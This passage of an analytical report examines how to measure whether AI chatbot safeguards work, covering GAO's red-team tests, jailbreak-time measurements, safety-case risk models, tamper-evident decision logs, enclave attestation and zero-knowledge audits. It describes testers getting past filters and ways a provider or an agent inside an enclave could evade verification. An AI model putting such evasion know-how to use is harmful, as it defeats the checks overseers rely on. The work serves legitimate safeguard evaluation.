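Each GAO test shows that one product had a gap in spring 2026. It doesn't show how often the safeguards fail, because GAO tested each platform only once. The Stochastic Parrot's *GAO's Chatbots Produced Attack Plans. The Coverage Split Over the Word "Failed"* (2026), an automated comparison of press coverage, notes that GAO described the sample as not statistically significant.

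One success in one test of a single platform is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a success rate as low as 5%. Pooling the four tests raises that lower limit to about 47%, but only if the tests were independent and shared the same underlying success rate. That assumption is doubtful because the same agency ran all four tests, on platforms it had chosen for their popularity. Both limits apply to how often investigators like these succeed when they have up to 24 working hours. They do not directly measure the share of individual harmful requests that the filters miss.

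A failed attack is harder to interpret than a successful one, because it shows only what those testers could not do in the time they had. Suppose ten testers spend 40 hours each and none gets through. If the chance of success is the same in every hour, the rule of three gives a 95% upper limit of 3/400 per hour, or one success in about 133 hours of work. At that rate, one attacker working for a weekend would probably fail, but 1,000 people trying for an hour each would produce seven or eight successes on average, and anyone who succeeded could tell the others how.

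When testers using common techniques succeed, more capable attackers presumably can too. A failed test is weaker evidence, because experts might still get through. GAO's result is therefore most informative about how little effort was needed, though professional investigators posing as beginners may be better at getting through than real beginners.

### Three ways to count effort

The UK AI Security Institute often reports how long an expert needs to find a universal jailbreak, one that works across many forbidden requests. The institute said in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that it had found one in every system it tested, but that the time needed to find one for biological misuse had risen 40-fold between two models released six months apart. UKTN (2025) described the change as a rise from minutes to several hours.

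This is a real improvement, and a pass-or-fail test would have missed it because both models failed. But anyone with a serious purpose can still spend several hours on an attack, and the comparison covers only two models and one kind of request. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, put the time for the latest models at about 30 minutes to five hours, depending on the provider, and attributed improvements mainly to developers' effort and investment rather than to more capable models.

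The times testers take to break a filter are comparable only if the testers had similar access. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI gave the institute's researchers non-public prototypes of its safeguards and models with the guardrails removed. Attackers have neither, so the researchers' hours may understate how long an outsider would need. GAO's covert accounts gave its testers access closer to an attacker's.

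Testers also have to count the people who never succeeded. If five testers get up to 40 hours each and three succeed after 6, 15 and 31 hours, those three times average about 17 hours, but that average excludes the 80 hours spent by the two who failed. The median for all five is 31 hours, and dividing the total of 132 hours by three successes gives 44 hours per success.

Success per attempt is easier to calculate, but its meaning depends on what counts as an attempt. In the Canadian audit, one attempt was a whole conversation of up to 20 turns. In its letter to GAO, OpenAI counted each response separately. Brinsa recounts that the company reviewed 325 ChatGPT responses and judged that three fell short of its current policy, a failure rate of 0.9% per response. GAO counted the same test as one success in one try.

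Both counts can be right, because an attacker doesn't need most answers to be harmful and can assemble a plan from answers that each look acceptable. OpenAI and GAO may also have applied different rules, since OpenAI judged responses against its policy while GAO judged whether the information as a whole was usable.

A low success rate per attempt offers little protection if attackers can easily make many attempts. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, 500 independent attempts will include at least one success more than 99% of the time. Account bans and identity checks help even if they don't improve the classifier, because they make repeated attempts harder.

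Bug bounties, in which a company pays outsiders who report ways past its safeguards, bring in far more people than a hired team and can run for as long as the product does. But they are the weakest of the three methods for measuring how well a filter works. The organiser rarely knows how many hours people spent without finding anything, so ten valid reports could mean a weak filter or a generous prize. No reports could mean a strong filter, a prize too small to attract anyone, or people selling what they found instead. The company usually also decides which reports are valid, so its published total is another self-report. A bounty would be much better evidence if participants logged their time and an outside judge ruled on the submissions.

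There is no accepted standard for this kind of testing. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, from the research centre GovAI, recommends that companies report in a standard form how easily testers can bypass their safeguards and how well the model performs once they have. A model might give much worse answers after a bypass, which a count of successful bypasses alone would not show. The paper also recommends reporting separate results for each major version of a product on offer, and false-alarm rates on harmless requests.

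### The UK institute's five steps

Red-team results are hard to judge if nobody has said what the safeguards were supposed to achieve. The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sets out a procedure that begins with that question. It is written for developers, and its five headings are:

1. **"State Safeguard Requirements."** The developer turns a policy, such as a ban on using the model for cyberattacks, into a requirement that the safeguards prevent such use. It should also name the kind of attacker it has in mind and state its assumptions.
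2. **"Establish a Safeguards Plan."** The developer describes its system safeguards, which stop people with access from getting harmful output; its access safeguards, which keep attackers out entirely; and its maintenance safeguards, which keep the others effective over time.
3. **"Document Evidence of Sufficiency."** This can include red-teaming, tests on existing datasets and automated attacks. Third parties should gather some of the evidence or assess what the developer gathered.
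4. **"Establish a Plan for Regular Assessment."** New jailbreaks can undermine safeguards that were adequate at launch, so the developer needs to keep testing them.
5. **"Decide Whether the Evidence and Assessment Plan are Sufficient."** The developer writes a justification, and the institute sees value in showing it to outsiders for criticism and publishing a version with sensitive details removed.

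GAO's tests provide evidence for step 3, but what they imply depends on step 1. If a company requires its safeguards to stop everyone, one successful attack shows that they don't meet the requirement. If it only requires them to make an attack too laborious for a beginner, the relevant number is the 12 hours, and someone has to say how many hours would have been enough.

The procedure leaves that last judgement to the developer, who has an interest in the answer. Outsiders can still use the steps to demand documents. If a company can't produce a written requirement from before the test, it can say afterwards that the attack was out of scope.

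### From testers' hours to an estimate of risk

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows one way to decide how many hours of adversarial testing are enough. Researchers from the institute contributed to the work. A safety case is a structured argument that a system's risk is below a stated threshold. The one in the paper concerns a hypothetical developer whose AI assistant could help a novice (someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000) cause large-scale harm.

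Experts first write requests that represent what someone trying to misuse the assistant would need. Red-teamers then try to get the assistant to answer each one, and graders score every answer from 0, for no help at all, to 1, for as much help as the assistant would give with no safeguards. Each red-teamer's results form a curve of requests fulfilled against time spent evading the safeguards.

Real bans would interrupt the testing and make the results erratic. The developer therefore tells testers when it would have banned them and adds time to their score. A separate team measures how long it takes to return after a ban.

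Next comes a model of the attackers. Expected annual harm is

*R* = *aD* ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

where *a* is the number of attempts a year, *D* is the expected damage from a successful one, *f*(*t*) describes how long attackers are willing to spend, and *p*(*t*) is the chance of success after time *t*. Safeguards change *p*(*t*) by slowing people down. If an attacker makes *Q* requests a day to an unguarded assistant, *r* requests take *r*/*Q* days. With safeguards they take *r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*) days, where *E*(*r*) is the evasion time from the red team's curves.

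Suppose 20 people a year attempt an attack. Ten give up after 30 days and ten after 90. The red team finds that each day of useful work with the guarded assistant requires two more days of evasion, so 90 days of effort yield only 30 days of help.

| | Chance of success after 30 days | Chance of success after 90 days | Expected successes per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 0% | 0.5% | 0.05 |
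| Assistant without safeguards | 1% | 5% | 0.60 |
| Assistant with safeguards | 0% | 1% | 0.10 |

The safeguarded assistant adds 0.05 expected successes a year, compared with 0.55 for the unguarded one. The developer multiplies this by *D* to get the expected damage and compares the result with its threshold. If someone published a universal jailbreak that cut the evasion time to zero, the added risk would return to 0.55.

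The developer in the example therefore keeps testing after launch and promises to correct any dangerous deployment within a month, by restricting access if necessary. In one simulation by Clymer and colleagues, risk took three months to cross the threshold after a universal jailbreak appeared, which would leave enough time for a correction. The three months depend on their example settings and would not hold for an attack that takes a few days.

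The argument also depends on who the testers are. They should be more competent on average than the novices they stand in for, have at least the same resources, earn large sums for succeeding, and hold no shares in the company. The version they test must have safeguards no stronger than those of the public version.

Most of the other inputs are expert guesses. Clymer and colleagues call theirs a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, and say that some of its assumptions are false but can be made to err on the side of caution. Too much caution is also a problem, because evaluations that keep raising false alarms burden companies and lose credibility. I would not rely heavily on a final figure like 0.05. The model is more useful for finding out which input the conclusion depends on, and red-teamers can at least measure *E*(*r*).

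GAO's result is a rough example of a bad value, because safeguards that delay an attacker by less than 12 hours hardly slow one who is prepared to spend weeks. But GAO stopped each test at the first potentially feasible information, so its times don't measure how long a complete set of requests would take. Its other finding, that the chatbots compressed weeks or months of research into hours, is about the difference between the table's first two rows. Testing that directly would require a second team doing the same task without a chatbot.

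### Retesting after a fix

After a successful attack, the provider usually announces an improvement, as all four companies did to GAO. Resending the original attack is a sensible first test, because if it still works, the fix has failed. If the filter now blocks it, the provider may have repaired the underlying weakness or only trained the filter to recognise that one attack. The example safety case guards against the second possibility by keeping the red team's queries out of training, except where the developer patches a specific vulnerability as it would for any user.

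Telling the two apart takes fresh attempts, with new harmful objectives and testers who are free to adapt to the change. The time limit, stopping rule and type of account should stay the same, or the times won't be comparable with the earlier ones. It helps to include both testers who know the old attack, who can find out whether a small variation of it works, and newcomers, who can show how long it now takes to get past the filter from scratch.

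Both groups should test through the public product, and someone should send harmless requests on the same subject to check for over-blocking. The retest should cover other kinds of harm too, because an update can improve resistance to one kind and reduce it for another, as happened with Gemini in the Canadian audit.

A small retest is weak evidence that a fix worked. If GAO retested a platform where it had succeeded and got nothing in 24 working hours, the change could easily be luck. If the chance of success stayed at 50%, a success followed by a failure would happen a quarter of the time. Even if eight of ten testers got through before a fix and only three of ten afterwards, chance alone would produce a difference that large about 7% of the time. Recording each tester's hours yields more information from the same people, because it shows when a fix has raised the typical time from 5 hours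 to 20, even if most testers still succeed.

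## Logs and cryptographic proof that the filter ran

Planted items, test accounts and red teams show how a filter treats the tester's own messages. A log of every decision could extend the check to everyone else's messages, but the provider usually writes that log. Cryptography can expose later changes to the log, and secure hardware can show which program made a decision, but neither shows that the decision was right.

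### What a decision record has to hold

An auditor needs enough detail to match a record with a real message and to work out whether the filter followed its own settings.

| Field | What an auditor can check with it |
|---|---|
| Message number and time | Whether the filter acted on this message before delivery |
| Filter version | Whether the version that testers examined made the decision |
| Hash of the input | Whether the filter read the message that the user sent |
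| Score and threshold | Whether the score called for a block |
| Action | Whether the log agrees with what the user saw |
| Later reversal | How often the provider overturned its own decisions |

If a record shows a score of 0.62, a threshold of 0.5 and the action "pass", the auditor can tell that something went wrong without reading the message. The auditor can also use the threshold field to spot an unannounced policy change on the day it happens.

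The hash is a cryptographic one, a short fingerprint that changes completely if a single character of the message changes. One hash may not be enough, because content filters often clean up text before classifying it, for example by stripping invisible characters, and a fault at that stage could remove the offending words before the classifier sees them. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) proposes recording both the file that an applicant submitted and the cleaned-up text that the model read. *Mandato* (2026), a design for logging the actions of AI agents, also stores the result of each rule the system evaluated, which helps when several checks contributed to one decision.

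Unlike the EU's database of moderation decisions, the log has to cover messages the filter passed as well as those it blocked. A reversal should be a new record that points to the old one, because overwriting the original decision would hide the mistake.

### Why an ordinary log is still a self-report

A provider normally keeps these records in a database that it controls. Staff can edit a row, delete a week or regenerate the whole table before an auditor arrives, and the result will look like an unaltered database. A detailed log is more useful than a summary, but it still comes from the company being audited.

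Zhao (2026) argues in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that a claim can be checked only if it specifies the policy and its version, the actions and period it covers, the records that would settle it, who writes those records, and a rule for reaching a verdict. In the paper's example, an invented firm says that a person approves every external email its AI agent sends. For one email, the agent's log contains a confirmation from its chat window, and the mail gateway recorded the delivery. But the firm's policy requires a formal grant from a separate authorisation server, and that server's log contains no grant for that email. An auditor who read only the agent's log would have accepted the claim.

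A filter's log needs to be checked against records that the filter doesn't write. The delivery server's records may show that a message went out even though the filter logged it as blocked. If one company runs both systems, it could falsify both sets of records, so the sender's and recipient's own copies are better evidence.

### Making changes detectable

A hash chain makes editing harder to hide. When the system writes record *r*ᵢ, it also computes

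*h*ᵢ = H(*h*ᵢ₋₁ ‖ *r*ᵢ)

where H is the hash function, *h*ᵢ₋₁ is the hash stored with the previous record, and ‖ means that the system joins the two before hashing them. If someone edits record 500, its hash changes, and so does every hash after it.

The provider could still edit record 500 and recalculate the rest of the chain. The chain protects the log only if someone outside the company already holds a later hash, which will no longer match. Checking a single record is also slow, because the auditor has to process every record between it and the outsider's hash. *Right to History* (2026) gives this as a reason to use a Merkle tree, in which proof size grows logarithmically with the number of records.

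A Merkle tree hashes each record, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash, the root, covers the whole log. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, gives an example with seven records. To prove that the fourth record is in the tree, the log supplies three hashes: one for record 3, one covering records 1 and 2, and one covering records 5 to 7. The auditor hashes record 4, combines the result with the three hashes in order, and checks that the final hash matches the published root. For a log of a million records, this kind of proof, called an inclusion proof, needs at most 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at the common hash size of 32 bytes.

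A consistency proof shows that the log has grown without any change to its older records. Suppose the provider published a root when the log held four records and another when it held seven. The proof is a single hash covering records 5 to 7. The auditor combines it with the old root and should get the new root. If the provider had changed any of the first four records, it could not feasibly find a hash that passes this check.

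A provider could run a filter log on these lines in five steps:

1. The system writes a record of each decision and gives the sender a signed receipt.
2. It adds the hash of the record to the tree.
3. Every hour, the provider signs the root and publishes it where it can't withdraw it.
4. With each new root, it publishes a proof of consistency with the last one.
5. When someone presents a receipt, it returns the record with an inclusion proof.

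The tree needs little computation or memory. *Lightweight Tamper-Evident Log Integrity Verification for IoT Edge Environments* (2026) reports a throughput of more than 130,000 log entries a second and memory use under 5 MB at 100,000 records.

Certificate Transparency shows that the approach works in practice. Web certificates are used to verify a site's identity, so if an authority issues one to the wrong person, that person can impersonate the site. The system records certificates in public logs, where a site's owner can look for any they didn't request. When a log accepts a certificate, it returns a signed timestamp, and anyone who has seen the timestamp can later demand proof that the certificate is in the log. If the log can't provide that proof, the timestamp is evidence of the log's misconduct. The designers intended browsers to eventually refuse certificates that aren't in any log,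 which gives issuers a strong reason to submit them.

Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that a dishonest log operator can show different people different versions of the log, each with valid proofs. Auditors can catch this by comparing the roots they received, or by accepting only roots that independent witnesses have also signed.

Unlike a certificate log, a filter's log can't be open to everyone, because it concerns private messages. Few users will ever ask for proof that a filter examined their message, whereas a site's owner knows which certificates it ordered and has a reason to check the log.

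### Decisions that never reached the log

If a message bypasses the filter without leaving a record, there is nothing to hash, and the log will still pass every test described so far. Deleting recent entries can also go unnoticed. *PerceptFence* (2026), a privacy system for AI assistants that watch a user's screen, has a hash-chained log whose checker accepts an empty list or one with its last entries missing. A published root would expose the deletion of records it covered, but not the deletion of newer records or the absence of records that were never written.

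Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, tested whether faults could accidentally leave decisions out of a system's log. The system decides whether an AI agent may use a tool, such as one that issues refunds, and saves a record of each decision before announcing it. If it can't save the record, it returns an error instead of a decision. Shaw gave every request a unique number, kept a separate list of the answers received, and crashed, froze or disconnected parts of the system. Across 70 runs and 155,946 requests, every decision the client received was in the log.

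Shaw then weakened the database so that it confirmed each record before writing it safely to disk. Crashes in five runs erased seven decisions that clients had already received, with at least one lost in each run. Every hash chain still verified, and only the comparison with the separate list revealed the losses.

The properly configured system had a different problem. It recorded 287 decisions for requests that never got an answer, and 4,548 other requests got answers only after the client's two-second deadline. The log was a reliable record of decisions but not of what happened next. Likewise, "blocked" in a filter's log may mean only that the classifier recommended a block.

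Saving every record first also limits speed. On Shaw's laptop, one customer's log sustained a median of 58.5 decisions a second with acceptable delays, or about 5 million a day. Shaw cites another prototype that handled 27,193 requests a second when it buffered its records, but about 242 when it forced each one to disk. A large platform would have to split its log into many chains or save records in batches. It would also need to decide what happens when logging fails. Holding back all messages is safest for the log but shuts down the service. Shaw's system has a second mode that lets the action proceed and stores a marker that no decision was available, so the gap is visible.

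### Checking the log with planted items

An outside tester can keep a separate list, as Shaw did, by sending planted items through ordinary accounts and noting what happens to each. The tester should wait until the provider has published the root for that period before asking for the records, because asking earlier would tell the provider which records to repair. Once the root is published, the provider can't add a missing record or change an embarrassing one without contradicting it.

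Suppose a tester sends 200 harmful items and then requests their records.

| What happened to the item | Log shows "blocked" | Log shows "passed" | No record | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 160 | 0 | 0 | 160 |
| Delivered | 4 | 30 | 6 | 40 |
| Total | 164 | 30 | 6 | 200 |

The tester saw 40 of the 200 items delivered, a miss rate of 20%. The log contains 194 of the 200 items and shows 30 as passed, which would give a miss rate of 15.5%. The log also wrongly lists four delivered items as blocked, which suggests that some verdicts have no effect, perhaps because the delivery system timed out before they arrived.

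Records are missing for six of the 200 items, or 3% (exact 95% interval 1.1% to 6.4%), and all six items were delivered. If records went missing regardless of the outcome, the chance that all six would belong to delivered items would be about 1 in 21,000. More likely, the filter never ran on those items or someone removed records of its failures. The inclusion proofs for the other 194 records would all be valid, so checking them would not reveal any of this. Adding harmless items to the test would show whether records of mistaken blocks also go missing.

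Even if all the records had been present and correct, the result would have had limits. As with misses, 299 items without a gap support only a claim that less than 1% of similar messages go unlogged, and 1% is 10,000 messages a day on a service that handles a million. The test items also have to take the same routes as users' messages. Suppose 2% of traffic comes from an old version of the app that skips the filter. If the tester spreads 300 items across all versions in proportion to their use, the chance that at least one takes the faulty route is better than 99%, but none will if the tester sends them all through the website.

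Like the canaries in an audit interface, planted items work only if the provider can't recognise them. The tester can use them to check the log's record of what was sent and what came back, but has to take the provider's word for the filter version and the score.

### Hardware that signs for the program

Secure hardware can provide evidence of which version of the filter ran. Some processors can run a program in an enclave, an isolated area whose memory even the machine's owner can't read or change. When the program loads, the hardware computes a hash of it, called a measurement. The hardware can then sign a statement, called an attestation, that contains the measurement and any data the program supplies.

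*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) applies this to the case of a developer who wants to keep an AI agent private but prove that a public filter checks it. The filter runs inside a wrapper program that handles everything entering and leaving the agent. The enclave loads and measures the wrapper first, then loads the private agent, which the measurement doesn't cover. After each response *r* to a user's input *x*, the wrapper computes Hash(*x*, *r*), and the hardware signs this hash together with the measurement.

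The user then makes three checks. The signature must be valid under the hardware platform's public key. The measurement must match the one the user, or someone the user trusts, calculates from the published code. The hash must match the message the user sent and the reply that came back. If all three checks pass, the published wrapper produced that reply to that message.

The researchers built the system on Amazon's cloud and simulated three kinds of tampering, none of which attacked the hardware. Verification caught a changed line in the filter's code in all 10 attempts, a changed byte in the attestation in all 100, and a changed response in all 100. Hashes and signatures should catch such changes by design, so the tests mainly confirm that the software uses them properly.

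Running in the enclave made the filters and the agent 25% to 38% slower. Each attestation took about 98 milliseconds to produce and 5 to verify. The machine cost $0.192 an hour, 18.5 times as much as the $0.0104 server used for comparison, mainly because the enclave has to hold the whole software environment in memory. The comparison server was very small, so the ratio could be lower for a service that already uses larger ones.

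The experiment used Llama Guard 3, an openly available model from Meta, as its content filter. On a public set of chatbot conversations, the filter's recall on unsafe content was 0.54 and its precision 0.59. If users sent it 1,000 similar unsafe messages, it would let about 460 through, each with a valid proof that the filter had run. Jin and colleagues warn developers not to advertise the system as proof of safety.

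Because the filter is public, a dishonest developer can test replies on a private copy until it finds harmful ones that get through, then serve them with genuine attestations. An agent that can run commands inside the enclave might also bypass the wrapper, unless the wrapper restricts what the agent can do.

The signature in the experiment also had two gaps. The wrapper sent text to Llama Guard through an outside company's API, so the attestation shows that the program made the request but not which model answered it. In a demonstration on Telegram, the signed hash included the response but not the user's message, so a developer could present the same attested answer as a reply to a different question.

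An attestation also covers only the reply it comes with. A developer could run an unprotected copy of the agent for users who never ask for proof. Client software could prevent this by refusing replies without a valid attestation, much as a browser can refuse an unlogged certificate.

### Attesting a filter that the provider keeps secret

Large providers rarely publish their classifiers, so users can't calculate the expected measurement. Bicakci's design for grant assessment also has to keep its scoring rules secret, because applicants who could read them would write to suit them. The funding agency publishes a signed list of hashes for the approved model, rules and instructions. The hardware measures what it loads, and an independent verifier compares the measurement with the list. Each assessment produces a signed bundle containing hashes, a timestamp and the output, and the bundle goes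 into a log like those of Certificate Transparency.

For a content filter, testers could measure the miss rate of one version, and an independent body could add that version's hash to the list. An attestation with each decision would then show that the tested version was still running. The hash must cover the threshold as well as the model, or the provider could change the filter's behaviour without changing the hash. Bicakci prefers that an independent body keep the list, since an agency that maintains its own list can approve whatever it likes.

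### Proofs without special hardware

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone prove that a calculation was correct without revealing its private inputs. A provider could publish a hash that commits it to one filter. It could then prove that this filter gave a given message a score of 0.31, without revealing the filter's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour). The proof relies on mathematics instead of a hardware maker's key.

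*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) applies such proofs to test results. The provider runs a private model on a public test set and proves that each output came from the model with the published hash. Users can later challenge the provider to prove that the same model produced an answer they received. With random challenges, the provider doesn't have to prove every answer. If 5% of answers came from some other model, 60 random challenges would catch at least one about 95% of the time. Users choose which answers to challenge after receiving them, so the provider can't use the published model for only those answers.

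*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) presents ZkAudit, which lets a provider prove that it trained its model on a hidden but fixed dataset, then answer audit questions about the data or the model with further proofs. One demonstration tested whether a film recommender ranked an item lower than expected, which resembles checking whether a platform has demoted a post. An estimate to within five percentage points cost $0.42, and one to within a single point cost $10.59. A copyright check on a set of flower photographs cost $108. The most expensive audit, which retrained the recommender to see how changes would affect its output, cost $8,456.

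*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) uses an enclave to produce the proof. The provider loads an encrypted model and the auditor loads an encrypted test, so neither sees the other's material. The enclave runs the test and publishes the overall score in a public log, with hashes of the model and the test. Users can later send their prompts to an enclave that will load only a model with the same hash.

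| Method | What it proves | What stays secret | Reported cost | Whom to trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof-of-Guardrail | A public filter program handled this reply | The agent | 25–38% slower; 18.5 times the hourly cost | The hardware platform and any outside model service |
| Attestable audit | The model that answers users is the one that got this score | Weights and test items | About 48 times the cost per token of a graphics chip; about 100 times slower | The hardware platform |
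| Zero-knowledge test results | The model with this hash gave these answers | Weights | 46 minutes per proof for a tiny language model | The cryptography |
| ZkAudit | The answer to an audit question about a model and its training data | Weights and data, but not the model's design | $0.42 to $8,456 per audit | The cryptography |

In the paper's summary, attestable audits cost 21.7 times as much as running the model on a graphics chip. But its detailed prices are $5.80 per 100,000 tokens (word fragments) for the audit and $0.12 for the graphics chip, a ratio of about 48. The 21.7 figure matches the cost of running the same model on ordinary processors without an enclave, so most of the expense comes from the lack of a graphics chip. Schnabl and colleagues expect an overhead of as little as five times on chips that support enclaves.

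Zero-knowledge proofs are quick to check but slow to produce. One proof for the language model in the third row, which has 250,000 parameters, took 2,781 seconds. At that rate, a test with 1,000 items would take 32 days on one machine, even if each item needed only one proof. Llama Guard 3 has 8 billion parameters, 32,000 times as many. ZkAudit's low prices are for small recommendation and image models. Proofs of training are also at an early stage, according to the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026).

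*Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Cordeiro Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) compares the running times of zero-knowledge proofs and enclaves. On very small models, a zero-knowledge proof took roughly 10,000 to 100,000 times as long as running the model, whereas published figures for enclaves with older image models were about one to two times. A compromise is to prove a random sample of decisions and protect the rest only with a hash chain. For the smallest model, proving one decision in 1,000 instead of one in ten reduced the average time per decision from about 59 milliseconds to 1.5.

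They conclude that full proofs suit occasional audits of single decisions, and that enclaves or sampling are better for heavy traffic. A live content filter handles heavy traffic, but a regulator might reasonably demand a full proof for a disputed decision if the classifier is small enough.

A valid proof can also mislead. Scaramuzza and colleagues point out that a proof about a committed model doesn't show that the public service runs that model. Showing this takes attestation or challenges to live answers. A good score on a known test set also doesn't guarantee good performance on other data. In *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) produced a model whose accuracy was provably over 99% on the audit data but under 30% on fresh data of the same kind. The provider therefore has to commit to the model before seeing the test items.

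### The privacy cost of keeping logs

A complete log of a filter's decisions is a record of what people wrote, including messages that broke no rule. A thief, or a government that demanded the log, could search years of private conversations. Even without the text, an entry showing that a message from a named account scored high for self-harm at two in the morning reveals a great deal about the person.

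Publishing the root of a Merkle tree doesn't reveal the log entries, so the provider can keep them private while outsiders use the root to detect tampering. The provider can also store less. The log in *PerceptFence* keeps details of each decision but not the screen text, speech or notifications that led to it. *Mandato* replaces sensitive values with hashes, so someone can later reveal a value and prove that it is the original. A user who appeals against a block could give the auditor the message to check against its hash in the log.

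A plain hash is poor protection for a short message, because anyone with access to the log can hash common phrases or a list of phone numbers and look for matches. The provider can prevent this by adding a long random value to each message before hashing it, and giving that value to the sender with the receipt. To erase a user's data later, the provider can delete its own copies of the message and the random value and leave the log intact. The tree still verifies, and a reader can learn practically nothing from the remaining hash.

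Reviewers can't judge a message from its hash, so a log that stores hashes instead of text can't be used to estimate the filter's miss rate on real traffic.

One compromise would be to keep every message for an hour, until the provider publishes the root, and then retain a random 1 in 1,000 for reviewers. An outside body would supply the random numbers after publication, so that the provider couldn't choose the sample. On a service with a million messages a day, keeping the sample for 30 days would mean storing about 30,000 messages at a time. If the filter had wrongly passed 0.2% of them, reviewers would find about 60 misses, enough for a useful estimate. They would also read almost 30,000 messages in which the filter had missed nothing, from people who probably never agreed to have their messages read.

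## Who does the testing: access, independence and law

Anyone with an account can send planted items through a filter, but only people the provider authorizes can read the filter's decision records, and some tests are illegal for almost everyone. Testers' access determines which claims about the filter they can check. How much readers should trust the results also depends on who pays the testers and who can block publication.

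### What each kind of access lets a tester check

The table lists the best evidence each kind of access offers on the five claims that make up "the filter works". A research interface here is one the provider builds for researchers or auditors.

| Access | It exists | It covers the traffic | It catches a stated share | It resists attackers | It hasn't changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public product | Blocks and notices | Planted items on each route | Misses among planted items | Direct attacks | Repeated tests |
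| Research interface | Little | Little without cross-checks | Violating posts still visible | Attacks, if it runs the live filter | Repeated queries |
| Filter scores and an off switch | Comparison with the filter off | Little | Error rates at every threshold | Attacks guided by scores | Small shifts in score |
| Internal records | Software and settings | Decision logs | Samples of real traffic | Attacks the provider noticed | Version history |
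| Staff | Descriptions | Known gaps | How the provider measured it | Known weaknesses | Recent changes |

A tester with an ordinary account can get some evidence on all five claims. But they can't tell whether a filter or the model's own training stopped an answer, and they can't see how the filter treats other people's messages.

A tester who can switch the filter off can separate its effect from the model's own refusals. Suppose a tester sends a chatbot 500 harmful requests and gets 20 harmful answers. With the filter off, the same requests produce 200. The model refused 300 requests by itself, and the filter stopped about 180 of the other 200, or 90%. Without the off switch, the tester would know that 4% of requests succeeded, but not that 40% would succeed if the filter failed.

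Internal records help with the second problem. Facebook's staff had estimated what share of hate speech the company acted on, but the public learned of those estimates only through a leak. What staff tell an auditor is still a self-report, but it can help the auditor decide what to test. For example, an engineer might mention that an old version of the app skips the filter, and the auditor can then send test items through that version.

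Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, argue that outsiders can't judge the most advanced AI companies without deep access. A company may run many versions of a model at once, including previews for partners and copies with different guardrails for particular customers. An accurate audit of the public chatbot could therefore miss a riskier version that the auditor didn't know about.

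### Testing on the provider's terms

Deep access usually comes with a contract. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that uses non-public information. A company could offer only the product with its strongest safeguards for testing, or withhold an embarrassing report.

Companies have promised little that would prevent this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the policies in which 12 AI companies describe how they will manage catastrophic risks. Every company scored 0% on committing to let outside evaluators report their findings without suppression. Another criterion was outside verification that safeguards against misuse, such as input and output filters, are strong enough. OpenAI and G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates,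 scored highest at 25%, and both reserved the right to decide whether to use outside verifiers. Anthropic scored 10%.

These scores measure written promises, and companies can do better in practice. OpenAI, for example, disclosed that the UK AI Security Institute repeatedly got past GPT-5.6's cybersecurity safeguards. But readers can't know what other companies' testers found and didn't publish. The wording of the promises also has legal consequences. Stelling and colleagues note that California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework. A company that promises outside testing only "as appropriate" would be hard to fine for skipping it.

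Testers who use ordinary accounts don't need the company's agreement. They choose the product, the date and the questions, and they can publish whatever they find, as GAO did after its covert tests of four chatbots. The company also has less opportunity to prepare special answers than it would on an audit interface. However, these testers can't see the company's records or turn the filter off, so they can often show that something went wrong but not why.

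The two approaches work best together, with an auditor who has deep access also checking some results through ordinary accounts. The audit contract would have to allow the auditor to run these checks without notifying the provider and to publish any mismatch.

### Audits under the EU's Digital Services Act

Article 37 of the Digital Services Act requires every platform and search engine with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to undergo an independent audit at least once a year. The platform chooses and pays the auditor. The Act forbids fees that depend on the result and limits how long one firm can audit the same platform. The auditor reaches a conclusion on each obligation, and the report goes to the European Commission, which can open its own investigation. If the conclusion is negative, the platform has to respond with corrective measures.

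Auditors must reach their conclusions with "reasonable assurance", an accounting term for high but not absolute confidence. Under "limited assurance", by contrast, an auditor reports only that they found nothing suspicious. Neither term corresponds to a statistical confidence level such as 95%. The EU's audit rules require evidence to be relevant, sufficient and reliable, but they don't specify how much is enough. One auditor could therefore give a filter a positive conclusion after testing 50 items and another after testing 5,000.

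*Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) examined how auditors used this freedom in four reports from the first published round, which covered August 2023 to June 2024. The accounting firm EY audited YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, and its rival KPMG audited TikTok. The study looked at three obligations: users' control over recommendations, the ban on profiling minors for adverts, and the ban on targeting adverts with sensitive personal data.

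Most of that isn't content filtering, but the auditors' methods matter for filters too. All four audits followed the international standard ISAE 3000, which allows auditors to inspect documents and settings, watch a procedure, question staff, seek confirmation from third parties, or repeat a procedure themselves. For a filter, the first four methods might establish that the company has set a threshold and that its engineers know what it is. Only repeating the procedure could produce an error rate, and the auditor would have to run enough well-chosen items through the filter.

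The published reports often gave little evidence. EY wrote that it had "validated with reasonable accuracy" that YouTube tells minors from adults, but gave no method and no accuracy figure. For Facebook and Instagram, EY took "reasonable certainty" about a user's age to mean the age the user had stated. Under that definition, a 13-year-old who registered as 19 would count as an adult, and the platform would still pass.

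KPMG tested one real filter, checking that TikTok's moderation system automatically blocks adverts containing forbidden keywords. The test is good evidence that the filter exists and acts on the words in its list, but it doesn't show what happens when an advertiser misspells a listed word or uses a synonym.

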